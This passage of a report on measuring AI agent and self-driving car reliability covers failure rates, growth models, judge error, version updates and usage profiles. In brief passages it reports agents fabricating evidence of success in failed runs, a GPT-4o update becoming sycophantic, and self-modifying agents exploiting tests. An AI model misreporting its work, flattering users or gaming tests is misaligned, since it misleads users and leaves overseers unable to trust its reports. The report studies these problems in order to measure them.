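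A mistake that recurs for the same reason is a more promising candidate for a fault. In Agarwal and Jain's tests, an agent would write a working server, confirm that it answered, and finish. The server then shut down along with the agent's session, so it was no longer running when it was checked. Agarwal and Jain wrote rules that detect such situations and either give the agent a specific instruction or block an action.

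Two researchers tested one set of rules on the 14 tasks it covered, with two attempts per task. The agent passed 17 of 28 attempts with the rules and 11 of 28 without them. It passed 10 of 28 when generic advice appeared at the same moments, so the content of the rules mattered and the interruption alone did not help. The rules' advantage over generic advice was 25 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 46). Both researchers co-founded the company that makes the software behind the rules.

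These recurring mistakes resemble faults in that a specific change makes them rarer. They differ in three ways that matter to a growth model:

- They do not appear on every run. Without the rule about keeping servers alive, Sol still passed 7 of 21 attempts in a separate test on service tasks, compared with 19 of 21 with it.
- Fixing the mistake may not fix the task. When the agent followed the procedure that the rules called for, it still failed 10 of 22 attempts.
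- Repairs can do harm. A general instruction to verify the work reduced passes from 20 to 16 out of 32 on tasks that the targeted rules did not cover.

Repairs to an agent are also hard to verify. When a conventional program fails on an input, one rerun after the fix usually shows whether it worked. An agent that makes a mistake on one run in ten has a 90% chance of passing the next run even if the repair did nothing. Ruling out the old failure rate with 95% confidence takes 29 consecutive successful reruns of the same task.

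Lists of failure types do not give a count of faults either. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen types, including hallucination, loss of earlier context and calls to tools that do not exist. Such a list helps an engineer know what to look for, but an agent that loses context in one conversation in 50 does not therefore have one-fifteenth of the possible faults.

### A failure rate needs no fault count

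None of this prevents a user from working out how often an agent will fail. The probability of failure on a random demand is still the average of the operations' failure probabilities, weighted by use. On each exact input, a deterministic program's failure probability is 0 or 1 and an agent's can also be anything in between, but the average is calculated the same way. The average is 0.10 for both the selective and the erratic agent.

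The rule for failure-free demands also still applies, so 3,000 independent tasks without a failure support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of tasks will fail. The argument uses only the overall probability of failure, so it does not matter how the failures are distributed among tasks. The claim covers only the version of the agent that was tested and the mix of tasks used in the test.

A growth model has nothing to add while the version stays frozen, because without repairs there is no growth to model.

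A fault count, if it were meaningful, would let a team forecast how much the agent could improve and how long that would take. A failure rate can't be used to make that forecast or identify what to repair, so developers still need debug testing to find recurring mistakes.

The two kinds of agent also call for different test designs. Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 runs and makes five attempts at each of 200 tasks. For the selective agent, the four extra attempts at each task add no information about the failure rate, so the test is worth only 200 independent runs. For the erratic agent it is worth the full 1,000. In general, if ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task and *k* is the number of attempts, then

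effective runs = total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, roughly the level in Agarwal and Jain's data, the test gives about as much information as 333 independent runs. A tester who wants only the failure rate should therefore run many different tasks once each. Repeats are useful for measuring how consistent the agent is, or when new tasks are expensive to build.

### When a run goes wrong

A per-task failure rate counts each run as one event, but a run may take dozens of steps. If each step had a small, independent risk of failure, steps would be a natural unit of exposure, and the standard reliability formula would apply within a run. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right would then complete 66% of eight-step tasks and 19% of 32-step tasks.

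*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs and finds that success declined with length on every task that was not trivial for the model. In its data, performance that looks comfortable at eight steps can be approaching zero by 32. But this decline alone does not show that the steps are independent.

For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,794 runs of 21 combinations of model and agent software on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. In each failed run, they marked the decisive error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

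The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but visible signs of failure typically appeared only around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23.

The most common cause, at 31% of failures, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. A false premise affects every later step that relies on it, so those steps are not independent trials, and multiplying per-step success rates describes these runs poorly.

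Errors also don't always lead to failure. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. In successful runs, the agent responded to a warning sign in 92% of cases, compared with 37% in failed runs. An agent that makes more errors per step but checks its work well could be more reliable than one that makes fewer errors and never notices them.

These timings depend on judgement made in hindsight. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run. Their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94), but they may have agreed partly because they started from the same draft. The medians describe only failed runs, so they do not give the risk of going wrong at each step. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many runs were still sound when they reached the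 step.

### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

Researchers can use METR's data to study that risk without reading individual runs. METR records how long each task takes a skilled human, runs agents on it, and fits a curve of success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

Ord (2025) noticed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a simple model fits these curves about as well as METR's own. If an agent has the same chance λ of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is exp(−λt). This is the formula for an unchanging program in steady use, with human minutes as the exposure. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day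 task.

The model predicts that the time horizon for 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 of the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves to the data, with the chance of success on a task of length *t* given by exp(−(t/s)^k), where *s* sets the time scale. The shape parameter *k* is 1 if the risk of failure is constant, less than 1 if it falls as the task goes on, and more than 1 if it rises. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

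The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, constant risk implies that it completes tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time. A Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives about 30 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, by Ord's account, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

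Ruiqi Zhao raises a more basic objection, which Ord had noted as a possibility in 2025. A curve across many tasks cannot show how risk changes within one. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant risk of 1 failure per hour and the other half a constant risk of 0.1. The overall success rate is then 64% for one-hour tasks, 48% for two-hour tasks and 34% for four-hour tasks. If all the tasks are treated as a single process, the risk appears to fall from 0.45 per hour in the first hour to 0.16 per hour between hours two and four. The risk within each task is constant, but it appears to fall because the longer tasks that an agent completes are mostly the easy ones.

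Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the risk within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task (34% in this example). If the risk falls as a task goes on, two successes are as likely as one success at a task more than twice as long, because the agent has to get through the riskier early stage twice. If the risk rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

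Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the risk clearly fell over the course of a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, the risk appeared to rise. The main analysis gave the same result for nine of the ten leading models in the newer data set, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated.

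Zhao also cites a simpler figure, from an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, that supports the same conclusion. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single success. It would be four times shorter under constant risk, and no shorter for a purely selective agent, which always succeeds or always fails at a given task.

A rising risk could mean that errors compound or that the difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao shows that METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations because no task appears at several lengths. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent given the task, and that difficulty per minute has the same distribution for short and long tasks.

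Human time may be a poor unit of exposure. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. It is therefore much easier to raise the 50% horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Khanal and colleagues found that, across ten open-source models, the average share of a task completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. An estimate of failures per human-hour from one kind of work cannot be applied to another.

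### Memory and shared conditions

Runs can also depend on earlier ones. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may record a false premise and act on it in later tasks, so its failures cluster. A test that wipes the memory before every task will miss these clusters. A tester can reset the agent between tasks if its users do the same. Otherwise, a longer unit of testing makes more sense, such as a week of work that starts from a realistic memory, although this leaves far fewer independent observations.

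Memory does not necessarily improve reliability either. Khanal and colleagues ran 396 tasks up to three times each with two kinds of agent software, one of which stored notes as it worked. On long tasks, the notes made results worse or no better for all ten models. The researchers also recorded "meltdowns", in which an agent stops acting coherently and uses its tools with no clear strategy. The strongest models, which attempted more ambitious plans, had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%.

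Runs with no shared memory can still depend on one another, because runs that start together may use the same overloaded server or meet the same outage of an outside service. Ruiqi Zhao looked for this in METR's data by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. The same-batch pairs were not noticeably more alike, but in simulations the test usually missed a modest correlation of 0.1. Xingyu Zhao recommends that testers record conversation boundaries, resets and the state of the service, so that analysts can group related runs instead of counting each as independent.

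### Judges that make mistakes

Every figure so far depends on an oracle that decides whether a run succeeded. The agent's own report cannot serve as that oracle. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that fabricated evidence of success appeared in 26% of failed runs, and that the fabrication usually began once the run was beyond recovery.

Automatic checks of the final result avoid that problem but can contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. They found clearly higher accuracy on the corrected set than on the full set.

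A wrong answer key makes an agent look selective, because a competent agent fails that task on every run, just as if it had a permanent fault. Repairing the agent will not help. If a judge instead misjudges 5% of runs at random, the agent looks erratic, and about 23% of tasks whose five runs all had the same true outcome will appear to have mixed results.

Many tasks have no automatic check, so testers use people or another language model as the judge. Xingyu Zhao notes that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers that resemble their own. Agreement between several judges does not rule out these biases, because the judges may share them.

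If a judge misses a share *m* of real failures and wrongly rejects a share *f* of good results, an agent with a true failure rate θ will appear to fail at the rate

q = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Suppose θ is 1%, the judge misses 10% of failures, and it wrongly rejects 2% of good results. The apparent failure rate is then 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the recorded failures are false alarms. A tester who knows *m* and *f* can solve the equation for θ, but a small error in *f* can change the result substantially. If the tester assumes *f* is 2%, the corrected estimate is 1.6% when *f* is really 2.5%, and 0.4% when it is really 1.5%.

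The judge's errors become a bigger problem as agents improve. If the judge wrongly rejects one good result in 1,000, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of a clean record over 3,000 tasks. People can remove these false alarms by reviewing every recorded failure, which takes less work as failures become rarer, but this review cannot find the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean tasks can support only an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%. The tester can learn what share the judge misses only by having people check a random sample of the runs that passed.

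## Whether evidence carries over from one version to the next

Every test described so far applies to one frozen version of an agent. Developers seldom leave a version frozen for long, so users need to know how much evidence the old version's record provides about the new one.

Growth models treat most earlier test data as still valid after a repair, because they assume that repairs are local. In the earlier Jelinski–Moranda example, the first repair removes one of 22 faults and leaves the other 21 unchanged, so every hour of earlier testing still counts as evidence about them. This assumption is often nearly true for conventional programs, because when a programmer changes a few lines, code that doesn't depend on them behaves as before.

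Retraining an AI model adjusts numerical weights that the model uses for every task, so a change meant to improve one behaviour can alter others, and nobody can list in advance which ones. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks and its successor fails 4%. The developers may have fixed a fifth of the old failures and changed nothing else. Or the successor may handle almost all the tasks the old version failed and fail on a mostly different 4%. The successor's failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, users who had learned which tasks they could trust the agent with must learn this again.

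An agent's success rate can also change while its model stays the same, because it depends on the tools the agent uses. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tested two language models on successive releases of desktop programs. In QGIS, a mapping program, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 41% on the oldest release to 69% on the newest, and Haiku's rose from 33% to 65%. Success rates were higher on the newest release than on the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and program, although nobody had designed these releases for AI agents. An interface change that confuses the agent could also lower its success rate. A frozen version of an agent must therefore include the exact release of every tool it uses.

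### Constant rates within a version and growth across versions

In steady use, the expected cumulative failures of a version that doesn't change rise in a straight line. Each release starts a new line with a different slope. Reliability growth across versions means the slopes tend to get flatter, and a growth model replaces the series of lines with one smooth curve.

Suppose version A fails on 2% of 1,000 tasks and version B on 1% of the next 1,000, for a total of 30 failures. If the failures are spread evenly within each version, a Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to them forecasts about seven failures in the following 1,000 tasks. If version C fails on 3% of those tasks, users will see about 30 failures. The failure times of A and B could not have predicted this increase, because they were recorded before the change that caused it.

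Reliability does grow across AI models, but unevenly. When Rabanser and colleagues plotted each dimension of reliability against model release dates, many of their measures improved only marginally. The exceptions were predictability and safety on τ-bench, and robustness on GAIA. Reliability improved moderately alongside capability on τ-bench, a closed simulation with well-defined tools, but more slowly on GAIA's open-ended tasks.

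### Growth models and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer the nearest real test of growth models on AI systems that change between versions. California requires companies that test these cars on its roads to report disengagements, which occur when the car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. Companies update the software throughout testing, so these reports cover many versions.

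*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. After each disengagement, every model forecast the median number of miles to the next one. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month and repeated this to check that the results did not depend on the placement. Random placement removes any clustering within a month, which may have made the data easier to forecast.

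The models disagreed, and u-plots showed that most were systematically biased. Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic, while Littlewood–Verrall and a model by Littlewood were too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated. Recalibration removed much of the bias from most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made Musa–Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models were about equally accurate, and all were more accurate than the recalibrated Goel–Okumoto model. Their final estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

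The models could therefore forecast a changing AI system once they had data on hundreds of failures. But Zhao and colleagues argue that a bad update does not affect the forecast until the next failure, so a good forecasting record cannot give high confidence in the forecast that follows the latest update, which is the one that matters most for safety.

This matters more when failures are rare. Version C in the earlier example fails about once in 33 tasks, so its users would soon discover the problem. But if the failure is a fatal crash that should happen once in 100 million miles, a company could drive a much worse version for tens of millions of miles before the first fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning road tests but reject them as proof that a car is safe.

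In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that a company would need sound evidence that each update makes dangerous failures rarer before it could rely on a falling trend in failures. They describe an argument that updates do this as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

They also object to measuring safety by disengagements, in which the driver takes over from the car. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so a fall in takeovers can be partly due to worse supervision. A company that wants a good figure also has a reason to reduce takeovers instead of hazards. Counts of how often people interrupt an AI agent would have similar problems.

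### How much the cars improved

From December 2017, California's reports gave the date of each disengagement, which allowed more detailed analysis. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied two years of reports from four companies. They fitted three growth models and a spline, a flexible curve with no preset shape, and adjusted for the miles each vehicle drove.

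In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed the same data with a simpler model, in which each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. The table shows both sets of results. The 95% intervals in the last column are calculated from the standard errors in the reanalysis.

| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (2021 analysis) | Monthly change in rate (2026 analysis) |
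|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 0.19 million | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 0.10 million | 58 | constant at 0.6 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

The 2021 analysis reports that Waymo's rate roughly halved. In the reanalysis, Waymo's improvement is not distinguishable from zero, because the interval for the change in its rate over 24 months runs from a fall of about 72% to a rise of about 28%.

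The difference comes largely from overdispersion, which means that counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, but Waymo's monthly counts had about twice that variance, which raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The downward trend looks weakly significant if overdispersion is ignored. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

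The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest clustered months, fleet changes and different routes as causes. Software updates could also contribute, but the reports that Hong and colleagues describe list the vehicle, date, place, cause and mileage but not the software version, so nobody can use them to compare releases. The earlier analysis found almost no difference between vehicles from the same company, so changes over time are a more likely source of the variation than a few bad cars.

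The growth curves also missed some of the pattern in the data. Hong and colleagues compared models by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). For Waymo, the three growth models scored within one point of one another, so the data could not distinguish them. The spline scored 13 points better than any of them for Waymo, and 19 points better for Pony AI. Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is also weakly supported, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

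Cruise remains the clearest case of growth. The interval for its monthly change excludes zero, and a 7% monthly fall compounds to a reduction of about 82% over two years. So growth across versions of an AI system can be measurable, but Waymo's 224 events over 2.7 million miles were not enough to establish it for Waymo.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its language model GPT-4o that passed its tests but made the model worse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

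OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination tipped the model towards sycophancy. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

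Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

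Growth models assume that the effects of separate repairs add up, and here they did not. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because the oracle was wrong. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and many users liked the flattering answers, so the A/B test counted failures as successes. A team that ran 3,000 tasks with thumbs-up ratings as its oracle could have concluded that the new version was more reliable.

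OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the quantitative results are good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The case shows that a developer with extensive testing and access to every earlier version can release a worse version without knowing it, although a single publicised case does not show how often updates make a model worse.

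### Comparing two versions

Analysts can keep data from several versions in one model if they record which version produced each failure. The version then becomes a covariate, a variable that helps to explain the failure rate. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, give the general form:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) exp(xᵢβ)

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline failure intensity, xᵢ describes the system and its conditions, and β measures their effect. If x is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, exp(β) is the ratio of the new version's failure rate to the old one's. The same model can include covariates for the agent's tools, the documents it searches and the rules for its memory, as Pan and colleagues recommend.

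Suppose the old version failed 20 times in 2,000 tasks and the new one 10 times in 2,000. The estimated ratio is 0.5, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 1.07, so the new version may be no better. If the counts have twice the Poisson variance, as Waymo's did, the interval widens to between 0.17 and 1.5. The model also cannot estimate the effect of a version that has not yet run. A version covariate can therefore help show which past changes helped, but a new version needs its own data.

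Pan and colleagues propose treating each update as a repair. The developer records what changed, tests the new configuration, and compares its failures per unit of exposure with those of the old one. After a change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, the developer must retest every part the change could affect, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. A change to a currency-conversion tool may require retesting only the tasks that use it, while a new model requires retesting all tasks.

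Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes many tasks if the developer tests each version on a separate sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 tasks for each version, and to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, about 23,500.

Running both versions on the same tasks can be much more sensitive than running them on separate samples. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 2,000 tasks and the new one fails 50. With separate samples, a difference of ten is well within chance. If the tasks are the same and both versions failed 35 of them, the comparison depends on the 20 tasks that only one version failed, 5 by the old version and 15 by the new one. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence that the update made the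 agent worse.

The gain is largest for selective agents and disappears for purely erratic ones. The developer should also draw new tasks for each comparison, because a team that keeps reusing one set will tend to fix the failures on those tasks in particular.

### A fresh test for every version

The safest policy, Littlewood's, is to restart the count of failure-free tasks after every change. To support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of tasks fail, each version must then complete 3,000 tasks without a failure. This is affordable for many office tasks if their results can be checked automatically, but the waiting time may be a bigger problem than the cost.

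GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A company whose agent handles 100 tasks a day would need 30 days without a failure to support the 0.1% claim. If it gathered the evidence in live use instead of testing each version before release, it would lack that evidence for about 40% of the time each version was in use.

Other components change too. If the company also edits the prompt every month and uses five tools that each have a new release every quarter, the agent's configuration changes about 37 times a year, or once every ten days. If the agent completes a thousand tasks without failure between changes, that supports only the claim that its failure rate is below 0.3%. The company can run more tasks between changes by grouping its changes into fewer releases or by delaying tool updates until the next test.

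Testing each new version from scratch is impractical when failures are rare and severe. Zhao and colleagues use a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, from the United States in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Repeating this for every software update is impossible, so researchers have looked for ways to use other evidence.

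### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Zhao and colleagues' 2019 version of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor gives two main figures. One is an engineering goal ε, a very low failure rate that the designers aimed for. The other is θ, the assessor's confidence before road testing that the system meets this goal. Many probability distributions fit these two figures, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim.

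For a system that has not failed, the worst case is simple. With probability θ, the failure rate is exactly ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. With probability 1 − θ, it is just above *p*, the limit that the assessor wants to claim. After *n* failure-free miles or tasks, the confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Each clean mile makes the second possibility less likely relative to the first. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for *n* gives

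n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The table applies this to two cases. For cars, *p* is the human fatality rate and ε is one hundredth of that rate. For an agent, *p* is one failure in 1,000 tasks and ε is one in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Fatality-free miles for a car | Failure-free tasks for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 830 |
| 50% | 273 million | 3,270 |
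| 10% | 476 million | 5,710 |
| Standard test with no prior belief | 275 million | 3,000 |

An assessor with strong prior confidence needs about a quarter of the RAND figure, and one with weak prior confidence needs almost twice the RAND figure. The two methods roughly agree when prior confidence is about one half. At a prior confidence of 95%, the formula requires no testing, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was meant to provide. The result is therefore only as reliable as the argument for the prior confidence, θ.

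Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that argument on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as a simple monitor that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The assessor might ask what share of similar subsystems, verified in the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. For a language model that acts alone, 90% confidence is harder to justify because no one can check its weights against a specification.

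Under this method, no amount of failure-free operation can support a claim of a failure rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. A single failure also greatly increases the mileage required. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the method requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference among failure rates. This is because the worst case after a failure is that a system meeting its goal would be almost perfect. Such a system would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the system does not meet its goal.

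Whether a prior distribution is conservative also depends on the question. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues show that the most cautious prior for a limit on the failure rate can be too optimistic for the average failure rate, and vice versa. An assessor who wants both figures has to find the worst-case prior for each separately.

### Carrying evidence from an old version to a new one

The 2020 paper extends the method to updates. The assessor adds a third figure, φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough to support the claim with θ at 90%. If φ is 100%, all those miles count for the new version and it needs no more. At 99% it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million more.

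The last figure means that the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably at least as good. This is because the 90% confidence in meeting the goal applied only to the old version, and the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse. If the assessor has separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, starting afresh would take 69 million miles.

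More miles on the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. A very long clean record suggests that the old version is almost perfect. The method then gives more and more weight to the worst case that the assessor's remaining doubt allows, in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one is not.

The same formula applies to the agent in the table above, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 tasks and a claim of one in 1,000. Suppose the old version passed 830 tasks without failure.

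| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 240 |
| 90% | 1,450 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

Even at 80%, the old record saves about 800 tasks compared with the standard 3,000. But if the assessor can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, a fresh test takes 830 tasks, and reusing the old record is better only if φ is above about 96%.

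A record of past updates is one possible source for φ. An assessor who starts with no view about how often updates do harm, and then sees *k* harmless ones in a row, should put the probability that the next is harmless at (k + 1)/(k + 2), which reaches 96% after 23 updates. At five updates a year, that would take more than four years, and someone would have to test each update well enough to know it was harmless. The calculation also assumes that future updates resemble past ones, which is doubtful when a developer replaces the whole model.

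A growth model could also supply a prior belief. Zhao and colleagues consider this a proper use of a trend, since testing the new version would then check that belief. But the model would need to be well calibrated at high confidence levels, so that forecasts made with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely tested for that.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer, with the same software. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. The benefit of more winter evidence levels off because the assessor's doubt about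 the comparison remains. They leave software updates to future work, and for a retrained model it would be much harder to find a measurement as direct as the weather.

How developers record failures also affects what evidence they can carry forward. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They find that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, it can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An agent's log should likewise distinguish unnecessary refusals from harmful actions and identify the version responsible.

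Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars. A company first deploys a few vehicles, so the total risk is small, and expands the fleet as failure-free operation supports stronger forecasts. A developer could similarly release an agent to 1% of its users first. This limits the harm from a bad update, but the developer will notice the problem only if it is counting the right failures.

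### Agents that change themselves

Some agents keep notes, edit their own instructions or write new tools for themselves. If every such change counted as a new version, an agent that saved a note after each task would never have a record of more than one task for any version.

One solution is to separate memory from configuration. Littlewood and Strigini's definition of an input includes leftover memory contents, so an agent's notes count as part of the input. A frozen version can include a fixed rule for writing and deleting those notes. Editing the agent's instructions, tools, permissions or weights changes its configuration and creates a new version.

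When a self-improving agent keeps a change, Pan and colleagues would treat it as a repair and give it its own version number. They would have an independent test compare failures before and after the change, and have a human approve changes with serious consequences. They would not rely on the agent's own test scores, because a change can damage abilities the agent already had, and a higher score may mean only that the agent has found a way to exploit the test.

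Frequent changes also leave little time to gather evidence about each version. If an agent handles 100 tasks a day and rewrites its instructions every night, a day without failures supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 3%. If the developer releases the changes weekly instead, 700 tasks without a failure lower that limit to about 0.4%.

Evidence carries over more easily for the parts of a system the agent cannot change. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent gate that checks each action against the agent's permissions before it takes effect. A payment limit in such a gate is conventional software and stays the same when the model is retrained. Its test record remains relevant, but Zhao and colleagues' warning about safety subsystems also applies. How often a gate fails depends on the requests it receives, and a new model may send requests the old one never sent.

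## Measuring how people use AI systems

To test a new version on realistic tasks, a developer first has to find out what tasks people will give it. Musa described Fone Follower with about ten operations, and an engineer could identify the code for each one. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable list. People ask ChatGPT for recipes, legal explanations and working programs through the same text box, and the same system handles them all.

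### Whose use the profile describes

In November 2026, Xingyu Zhao argued that a language model has no single reliability, because reliability is specific to a group of users and how they use the model. Users differ in what they ask for and in what they count as a failure. Someone checking a drug dose may prefer no answer to a guess, while someone brainstorming company names may count a refusal as a failure.

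Zhao's example is a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions but cannot change accounts. The company will accept a version only if it is 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of its own customers' billing conversations. If testing gives an estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9%, the company should not accept the version, even though the estimate is below 2.5%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a complete claim has to specify the users, the unit of use, the kind of failure, the version and the level of confidence.

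Some evidence suggests that users of the same product experience different reliability. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. Sessions with novices were at least partly successful 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for users of intermediate skill or better, after adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. Novices' sessions therefore failed outright almost three times as often. The size of the gap is uncertain because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes well may look more expert.

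Zhao adds that an agent's profile must cover the state of the environment, the available tools, the agent's permissions and how people intervene. "Delete the old files" is a different demand in a scratch folder than on a company's main server. Zhao leaves a full framework for agents to future research, and nobody has yet tested the whole framework proposed for language models.

### How finely to divide requests

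OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into 24 topics. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the topic "Seeking Information" includes both interpreting symptoms and celebrity trivia. If a model handled trivia well and symptoms badly, its failure probability for the whole topic would depend on the mix of questions, just as the failure probability of fax forwarding in Musa's example depended on the share of foreign numbers.

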